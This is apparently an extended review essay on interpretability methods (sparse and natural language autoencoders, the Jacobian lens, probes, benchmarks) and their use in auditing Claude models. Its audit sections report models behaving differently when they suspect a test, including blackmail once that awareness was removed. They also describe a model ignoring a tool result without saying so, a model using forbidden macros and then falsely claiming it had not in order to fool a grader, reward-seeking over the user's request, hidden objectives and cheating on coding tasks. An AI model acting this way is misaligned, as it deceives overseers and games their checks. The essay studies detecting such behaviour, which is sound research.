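In the first type of test, steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misconduct, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the model. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some of the directions combined evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but considered this less likely because the prompts and features didn't refer to right and wrong.

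Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on some tests. Even with the most effective steering, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time on the first type of test and over 40% on research sabotage. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* stressed that the results don't suggest the model was secretly misaligned. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training, but cautioned that their absence wasn't conclusive. Readers have to rely largely on Anthropic's own account for these findings.

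The features were much less informative when nobody was steering the model. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from an earlier version. Among those that didn't mention a test, the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. They may contribute to the model's good behaviour, but most of the variation must come from something else.

The audit confirmed that evaluation awareness had grown, and it added evidence that awareness affects behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. The dictionary wasn't clearly necessary for this. In longer automated audits, two directions in particular increased several kinds of bad behaviour: the feature for fake or suspicious content, and a direction derived from a simple pair of prompts. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the change from 0% to 8% to activation steering alone.

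Another method in the same audit didn't use activations at all. It exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{amplified}} = \mathbf{z}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{z}_{\text{old}})$$

If a token scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, with $\alpha = 1$ it scores 3 in the amplified version. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the amplified version mentioned tests more often and sometimes earlier. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 gave no sign of recognising a test, but the amplified version did. This also suggests unspoken evaluation awareness, though it can't show whether that awareness affects the model's behaviour.

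### Turning activations into text

Anthropic continued to use sparse autoencoders in its audits. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the company's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features for strategic manipulation, security bypasses and avoiding suspicion. The researchers used attribution to find which features affected the model's output. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that someone still has to interpret the complex output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs.

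A natural language autoencoder is meant to produce an explanation that people can read directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first, $V$, turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a short text. The second, $R$, has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h}))\|^2$$

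If the text leaves out something important, the second copy's reconstruction is likely to be less accurate. The team trained these autoencoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To make it readable, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. The explanations still contain many false claims about what the model has just read. The team found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true.

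The clearest discovery with this tool was a fault in Opus 4.6's training data. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that, long before it began to answer, the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and it later found such examples. Researchers had already seen the behaviour, but the tool led them to a previously unknown cause that they could check independently. A direct search for mismatched languages might have found the same examples, but the team didn't compare the two methods.

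Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before it used the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team thought the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. Automated behavioural testing had found the problem, and interpretability helped explain it.

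A case from Mythos Preview's training shows that claims about motive are much harder to check. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway, then added a variable stating that it hadn't. The explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader. The false statement was visible in the script, but only the explanations suggested why the model had made it.

The team ran a simpler experiment on Opus 4.6 to support the idea that such explanations can reflect what affects a model's choices. The user asked for an odd number, but other instructions implied a reward for an even one. Opus 4.6 almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then chose odd numbers more often than with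 random steering. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

The researchers also studied unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate.

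The team acknowledged that these figures are useful mainly for comparing one set of tests with another. Suppose, for illustration, that the method wrongly flags 1% of explanations and that its errors are independent. With 50 explanations per response, it would flag $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of responses in which the model had no such awareness. The low rate on ordinary coding sessions is reassuring, but the method can also miss awareness. In a blackmail test, the model voiced awareness in more responses than the method flagged.

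The tool's compute requirements also limit where auditors can use it. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so the team considered it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The tool suits close investigation of a suspicious passage better than constant monitoring.

### A second attempt at the hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the model from the March 2025 experiment to compare several tools on one task, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The team trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder without the invented documents about reward models, so neither could retrieve them from its own training text.

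| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of the sparse autoencoder | Effect of the natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable improvement | The auditor could identify the objective |
| All of it | No reliable improvement | The success rate rose |
| Pretraining data only | No reliable improvement | No benefit, because search alone worked well |

The sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Auditors who could search only the pretraining data did better than those who could search everything. They often found the invented documents almost at once, whereas the others tended to look for the cause in data from later training.

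The natural language autoencoder had some advantages that might be missing in other audits. It began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already contained some information from the documents. The team argues that an auditor of a production model would also start from a copy of that model. More importantly, the team trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, its explanations mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, although two researchers checked the grader against their own judgements.

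Even so, this is the most informative comparison among these cases, because the tools were tested on the same task and compared with a plain search of the training data. It supports using natural language autoencoders when auditors don't have the training data, but gives no support for using sparse autoencoders trained on general text.

### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described another way to turn activations into words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't require a dictionary or a second language model. For each layer $\ell$, it estimates how a small change to the activation at one token affects the final layer at that token and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

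$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix, then converts the result into scores for possible tokens, as the model does at its last layer. The highest scores go to words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, skips the matrix and produces mostly unreadable results in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens can directly identify only concepts that correspond to a single token.

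Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to study Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness in a blackmail test. Words related to fiction appeared in its output while the model was still reading the prompt. The team removed the directions for these and similar words and compared 180 runs with and without the change. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13, or about 7% of runs.

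This agrees with the 2025 system card's finding, although the team compared the altered runs only with unaltered ones, not with runs in which it had removed random directions. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. The experiment therefore confirms that evaluation awareness was one reason for Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but not the only one.

The team also examined puzzling transcripts from audits of other production models. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditor supplied fake search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus 4.5 left these results out of its answer and reported made-up research progress instead. From the answer alone, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model had overlooked the results or distrusted them. Words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared in the lens, which suggests that the model had recognised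 an attempt to manipulate it. This helps explain the omission, which the auditor had already noticed without the lens.

In the hidden-objective model, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the lens's output at the start of answers, even to unrelated questions. Neither appeared in a version trained without the objective, and the logit lens didn't reveal them in the hidden-objective model. This is a good comparison of the two lenses but not a blind audit, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have seen them mixed in with ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

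In a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, the lens similarly showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests. But these words had already appeared after the model trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat on real tasks. They might therefore reflect what the model had read as well as what it was inclined to do. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised misbehaviour could become automatic and no longer show up in the lens, so the absence of such words would not rule it out.

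## Whether the examples are still hand-picked

Stephen Casper's complaint about cherry-picking concerned image classifiers, but it also applies to most published results on production models, because they are case studies that researchers chose to write up. In their papers on Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers disclosed most of the choices a critic would ask about, but they seldom reported how much each one mattered.

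### Where selection enters

| Choice | Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model | The residual stream at the middle layer | MLP blocks at every layer, with attention patterns held fixed |
| Features shown | Four lead features with straightforward meanings | Features from the traced graphs, plus a display of random ones |
| Text shown | Excerpts from the 20 texts that activated each feature most | Excerpts from strongly and weakly activating texts |
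| Prompts | A multi-step example that the team called "somewhat cherry-picked" | Successful cases, which the team called a "biased sample" |
| Names and groups | Labels written by Claude or by hand | Labels and groups made by hand |
| Interventions | Strength chosen for each feature | Layer usually chosen for the largest effect |

Templeton and colleagues picked Sonnet's middle layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there, so the abstract features they found are weak evidence about the other layers. Google DeepMind did not have to choose a layer for two smaller models, because Gemma Scope covers every layer of both.

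The Sonnet team wrote that its four lead features were "not intended to be a representative example of all features". The team wanted only to show that interpretable features exist, and four good examples are enough to show that.

The excerpts make a feature look cleaner than it is, because weak activations fit the label less well than strong ones. Readers could click through to a larger sample that the team drew at random from evenly spaced levels of activation. That sample probably also makes features look cleaner than they are, because most activations are weak and sampling evenly across levels overrepresents the strong ones. The team chose its example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons.

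Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the limits of their tools had shaped their choice of cases. Their graphs can't explain why an attention head attends to particular tokens, so the researchers focused on prompts where that didn't matter much. Someone who generalised from the published cases would therefore underestimate how much of Haiku's computation depends on attention.

The team that studied Haiku called its diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". It left readers to judge whether its groups of features made sense, and didn't measure how much of Haiku's behaviour each diagram accounted for. But it published the fuller graphs in interactive form, so readers can see what the diagrams leave out.

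The choice of intervention is easier to overlook than the choice of examples. The Sonnet team found that the strength needed for an interesting effect varied by feature, and typically tried values between −10 and 10. The Haiku team usually tried an intervention at several layers and kept the layer where it worked best. The reported effects are therefore larger than a typical attempt would produce. This selection matters less when the result is very specific, as when swapping in California features produced "Sacramento".

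### What random samples show

The Sonnet study's best reply to the cherry-picking charge is its comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each one, then used it to predict activations on text it hadn't seen. Templeton and colleagues found the features significantly more interpretable on average. In another automated test, descriptions of random features also matched the text that activated them better than descriptions of neurons in the previous layer did. When the team inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

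The features weren't just copies of neurons, either. In a random subset from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons were so hard to interpret, so neurons are a weak baseline. A random sample of features also differs from a random sample of what the model does, because it gives a feature that fires once in ten million tokens the same weight as one that fires constantly, and it can't include anything the dictionary failed to reconstruct. OpenAI published no comparable scores for GPT-4.

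In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained their own dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and drew 200 live features at random from each. A language model described each feature from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most, then judged which of 100 new texts also activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one type of dictionary, the language model was right 90% of the time on average.

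### Anthropic's evaluations of August 2024

Anthropic developed harder tests after the Sonnet study because its researchers kept finding features that didn't quite fit their labels. A "flower" feature, for example, might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

In the contrastive test, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or a sham election. The researchers look for features that fire on only one of them. Claude then sees other texts that activated such a feature and picks which of the two sentences would activate it. In the sort test, Claude sees the strongest examples for each of two features and decides which feature a further example belongs to. This can show whether features with similar labels differ in a way a reader could recognise.

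Anthropic used these tests to compare six kinds of dictionary on a medium-sized, non-frontier model. The newer kinds did better than the standard one, but the tests couldn't reliably separate the newer kinds from one another.

The researchers kept three of many candidate measures. They chose the ones that improved as the dictionary's loss fell, because earlier experiments had persuaded them that a lower loss meant better features. This was a reasonable way to discard noisy measures, but it means the three can't serve as independent evidence that a lower loss makes features more interpretable. A measure that got worse as the loss fell would have looked unreliable and been dropped.

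### How a convincing label can be wrong

Random sampling doesn't help if the method of judging each feature is flawed. Bolukbasi and colleagues described one such flaw in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early Google language model. A neuron could appear to encode a single, simple concept when it encoded something far more complex. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets researchers commonly use, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible sentences.

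Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets, because a single dataset can mislead. Suppose that in a collection of film reviews, the sentences that most activate a neuron are all about acting, while in an encyclopedia they are all about elections. Either collection alone would suggest a simple label, and a test on more text from the same collection would confirm it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed a version of the multi-dataset test when it fired on foreign-language text and on images, but it was one of the four chosen features.

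A score can also be high because the feature is trivial. If a feature fires only on the word "nature", the description "the word 'nature'" will predict its activity almost perfectly. Researchers learn what was in the prompt, which they could already see, but nothing about what the model computed.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. A model with random parameters has learned no concepts, so a good test of learned features should give it a low score.

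The team drew 100 features at random from each dictionary. A large language model described each feature, then judged whether the feature fired on highlighted tokens in new examples. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Several other common measures, including variance explained, were also similar.

As a further control, the team replaced every token's representation with new random numbers each time the token appeared, and scores fell close to chance. The test could therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it couldn't show whether the structure came from training.

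One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages. Suppose an activation is $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of feature values that are mostly zero and $\mathbf{D}$ contains the features' directions. If a layer multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by a random matrix $\mathbf{W}$, the result is

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}$$

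The directions have changed, but the sparse list $\mathbf{z}$ is the same, so a dictionary may still recover it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with such steps might even make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect explains the main result.

Other researchers replied that the scoring was at fault. Features that respond to single tokens are the easiest to describe, so they can raise the average score without representing anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues found many such features in their randomised one-layer model.

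The Pythia results support this reply. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, but not in random ones, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as they should if those layers represent more abstract ideas. The team also said it was not claiming that sparse autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

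The effect of size is more troubling. The random version of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low, in line with the one-layer result, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed in larger models. The check worked on a very small model but became less informative on bigger ones, so nobody can assume it would work on a model the size of Sonnet.

This leaves a gap in the evidence for Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues hand-picked its most impressive features, such as the one for functions that add numbers, which can't be explained as responses to single words. They judged the 100 randomly chosen features with the kind of score that random networks can also do well on. They also compared those features with neurons rather than with features from a randomised copy of Sonnet, which would have been the more informative control.

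### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the dictionary, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting value, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

These dictionaries did almost as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept, such as a person's profession, with a single feature. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of factual editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

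But these directions were only partly random, because training could move each one a long way from its starting value towards something useful. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any target perpendicular to that value, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Training could also adjust the encoder freely.

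Dictionaries with fixed random directions are a stricter control, and they did worse on some tests. In one comparison they explained 58% of the variance, against 85% for a fully trained dictionary and 79% for one with directions kept near their random values. On factual editing they scored 0.57 to 0.62, while fully trained dictionaries scored about 0.72 to 0.74. But in one setting, the fixed and fully trained dictionaries both scored 0.70 at detecting concepts with a single feature.

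That tie probably reflects another kind of selection, done by a computer program. The concept test picks the best feature from a dictionary of 73,728 or more, and with so many candidates some will match a concept by chance. OpenAI's yes-or-no tests on GPT-4 have the same weakness, because the dictionary contained far more candidates than the residual stream it was compared with.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so they could check directly whether a dictionary had found the true features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK, the type that OpenAI used on GPT-4, recovered 43%. The artificial features occurred independently of one another,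 unlike concepts in real text, so the percentages may not hold for real activations. But the experiment shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features. The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Ten good cases out of how many?

Case studies also don't show by themselves how often a method works, and no test of individual features can solve that problem. Suppose a team publishes ten good explanations of how a model answered a prompt. The method worked on 25% of prompts if the team tried 40, but on only 2.5% if it tried 400.

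For an auditor with five suspicious answers to explain, the difference is large. If the answers resemble the team's prompts and succeed or fail independently, the chance of explaining at least one is

$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - 0.975^5 \approx 12\%$$

The number of attempts also affects whether readers should believe the ten published explanations. Suppose the method produces a convincing but false explanation for 2.5% of the prompts it can't explain correctly. Among 40 prompts, there would be about one false explanation, so most of the ten would probably be sound. Among 400, there could be about ten, as many as the team published. Follow-up experiments can identify false explanations, but only if a false explanation would fail them.

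Anthropic estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, which makes the Haiku study less open to the charge of choosing examples. The estimate is rough because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying. Templeton and colleagues gave no success rate for Sonnet.

### Tasks fixed in advance

A study without these faults would use prompts supplied by outsiders or drawn at random from real use, and would report the result for every prompt. The researchers would choose the strength and layer of their interventions using one set of prompts and test the interventions on another. The people naming the features wouldn't know whether each one came from the real model or a randomised control.

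None of the production-model studies described so far does all of this. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they neither preregistered their hypotheses nor made a blinded comparison. They tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing their cases, which reduces the risk that they chose cases because the validation had worked. They also argue that qualitative investigations are the best test of a method, just as a microscope's value lies in the discoveries it makes possible. This is a good defence of the claim that a mechanism exists, because one well-tested case is enough to establish that, but it gives an auditor no estimate of how often the method will produce an answer.

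Some of the published work comes closer to avoiding hand-picked examples. The Haiku team checked its addition features on every sum of two numbers below 100, so there were no examples to select, and it tested its rhyme intervention on a random sample of poems. In the hidden-objective audits, the auditors had to find a flaw that someone else had planted, much as in Casper's own 2023 challenges.

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, goes further by setting the same tasks for every method. It has two tracks, covering four tasks and five models. In the first, a method has to find the components and connections that matter most for a task. In the second, it has to find where a model stores a particular intermediate value, such as the digit carried in a sum. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons on the second track.

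A researcher can't choose a flattering prompt on such a benchmark, but whoever sets the task has to know the right intermediate values. This limits the benchmark to fairly tidy problems, which was another of Casper's complaints. The models it tests are also open and much smaller than the ones companies sell, so nobody has yet run a comparable test on a model like Sonnet or Haiku.

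## Whether the tools beat simpler methods

Casper wanted researchers to choose a task in advance and then show that their tool matched or beat simpler methods on it. In 2025 several groups tested sparse autoencoders this way, and the simpler methods usually did better. But these groups mostly tested whether the autoencoders could detect or promote concepts that someone had already named. They also used models with no more than 9 billion parameters, far smaller than those in the laboratories' best-known demonstrations.

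### The linear probe

The usual rival is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect texts that do and don't involve a concept, label them, and record the model's activation $\mathbf{x}$ for each. Training then finds a direction $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ that make this probability high for texts with the concept and low for the others:

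$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

Suppose training gives $\mathbf{w} = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. For the activation $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1)$, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$ is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which gives a probability of 95%. For (1, 3), it is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, which gives 27%.

Researchers can train the same kind of classifier on a dictionary's feature values, usually keeping only the few features whose average values differ most between the two groups of texts. An ordinary probe can use any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so. Researchers therefore expected dictionaries to help most when examples were scarce, labels were unreliable or the probe had to work on unfamiliar text.

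### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added, then tested the probes on prompts from other datasets with different jailbreaks. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones. For example, one might quote a dangerous request but ask only for synonyms of its key words.

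The ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe on a single dictionary feature did much worse, even on its training prompts. A probe on about 20 features fit the training prompts and was nearly perfect on similar new ones, but it did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The original Gemma Scope dictionaries were not trained on Gemma's own chat replies, so the team finetuned them on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. The team also trained an ordinary probe on the dictionaries' reconstructions. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower than a probe trained on the original activations. Finetuning the dictionary narrowed the difference to 0.039. The dictionaries had therefore lost some information about harmful intent, as Anthropic's experiments with classifiers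 on Sonnet also suggested.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionary. While inspecting its features, the team noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Removing this and other accidental differences before the final test also helped the ordinary probe.

Smith and colleagues weren't sure that even a perfect dictionary should have won. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once, in which case a probe that uses only a few features would miss part of it. Their result shows that these dictionaries were a poor choice for this task, but not that their features were wrong. It also shows how well a probe that needs little compute can monitor a model. That probe reads the model's activations too, so examining activations was useful here even though breaking them down into features was not.

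### A comparison on 113 tasks

The dictionary could have done poorly on one task by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They worked mainly on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

The team imagined a practitioner who tries five methods on each task, including the linear probe and a small neural network, and keeps the one that does best on validation data. The team then added dictionary probes to the options and measured whether results improved on separate test data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many dictionaries and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test.

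With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding dictionaries brought no meaningful improvement on average when training sets had as few as two examples or when one class made up only 5% of the examples. When up to half of the examples were mislabeled, a dictionary probe had no meaningful advantage over a linear one in a direct comparison.

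Dictionary probes also often did worse than linear probes on eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text. In a task that required detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the team translated them into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had fired in several languages, but one feature from each model isn't enough to tell whether model size explains the difference.

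These two studies aren't fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But neither team had a reason to hope for a negative result. Nanda's group had invested heavily in dictionaries. In a post about the larger study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote, "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

### How a stronger baseline changes the result

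Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Anthropic had found an advantage for features in some of its tests on Sonnet. Anthropic's classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while their probes used only the last token. When they copied Anthropic's approach on 60 of their tasks, dictionary probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%.

The baselines still used only the last token, so the team also gave them access to the whole prompt. For a prompt with activations $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_T$, the new probe computed

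$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{\mathbf{x}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}}}$$

Training sets both $\mathbf{v}$, the direction to look for, and $\mathbf{q}$, which determines each token's weight. When this baseline was included, dictionary probes won only 8.7% of the time. More than half of their apparent wins had come from comparing a probe that read the whole prompt with one that read only its end.

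Anthropic's baseline used the whole prompt, but it did so by separately taking the highest value that each number in the activation reached across the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method works poorly, probably because individual numbers in an activation have no particular meaning. The weak baseline is only a possible explanation for Anthropic's result, because they couldn't repeat the test on Sonnet or use Anthropic's dataset. That dataset may also have been one of the few that suit dictionaries.

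Smith and colleagues also point out that in a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, dictionary probes won on safety-related datasets but were compared only with single-token baselines. They cite a more convincing success from 2024, when Adam Karvonen and colleagues used features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). This worked better than the alternatives when there were few labelled examples. Smith and colleagues consider such successes somewhat niche, because a regular expression is a simple concept that a dictionary can easily capture.

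### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and for making a model write about it. The tests covered two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

For detection, a language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, along with harder test examples that used related words in a different sense. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

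$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question would therefore score zero.

| Method | Detection score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: finetune a small set of added parameters | Not tested | 0.615 |
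| ReFT-r1: learn one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means: subtract average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

The dictionary's poor detection score came largely from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best matched the training examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. But a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914, so the detection task was too easy to show much about which method best captures a model's concepts.

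The steering result is harder to blame on labels, because choosing a better detector didn't improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered even worse than dictionary features, so a direction that reveals a concept may not be good for producing it. Difference in means, the simplest alternative that also adds a direction to the activations, beat the dictionary at both detection and steering.

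Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underrated dictionaries. They discarded the automatic labels and matched Gemma 2 9B's features to tags, such as "baseball", that people put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but prompting still did better.

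This is the best result for dictionaries on the benchmark so far, but it has two weaknesses. Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had already found a well-matched feature, so the result doesn't show how well a dictionary would steer towards an arbitrary concept. They also took the LoRA scores from the original study, which used other concepts. Prompting did better with the new concepts than with the old ones, perhaps because the new ones were simpler, so LoRA might have done better too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for controlling a product.

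### Do better training scores lead to better results?

If dictionaries do worse than simpler methods only because the technique is still undeveloped, better dictionaries should do better on these tasks. Developers usually judge a new design by how accurately it reconstructs activations with a given number of active features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains by that standard carry over to eight measures, including performance on practical tasks such as removing knowledge from a model. They trained over 200 dictionaries with seven designs, mostly for Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 160M.

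Better training scores didn't reliably lead to better results. Matryoshka dictionaries, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes to learn both general and specific features, reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other designs. But they showed less absorption, in which a specific feature stops a general one from firing. Growing a dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and interpretability scores for every design but increased absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka dictionaries.

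Some of the other measures may be at fault. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has confused a profession with a gender. Researchers turn off the features most closely tied to gender and measure how much better the classifier becomes at recognising the profession. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that when researchers turned off 500 features, scores on this test fell as dictionaries trained. A related measure had the same problem. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal could give lower scores to dictionaries that had recovered the features better.

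Chanin recommends abandoning both measures, which weakens part of the evidence for Matryoshka dictionaries. The most reliable measure in the audit used the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, who had compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better on the tasks, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Their improvement in reconstruction was clearer.

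### Small models on the critics' side

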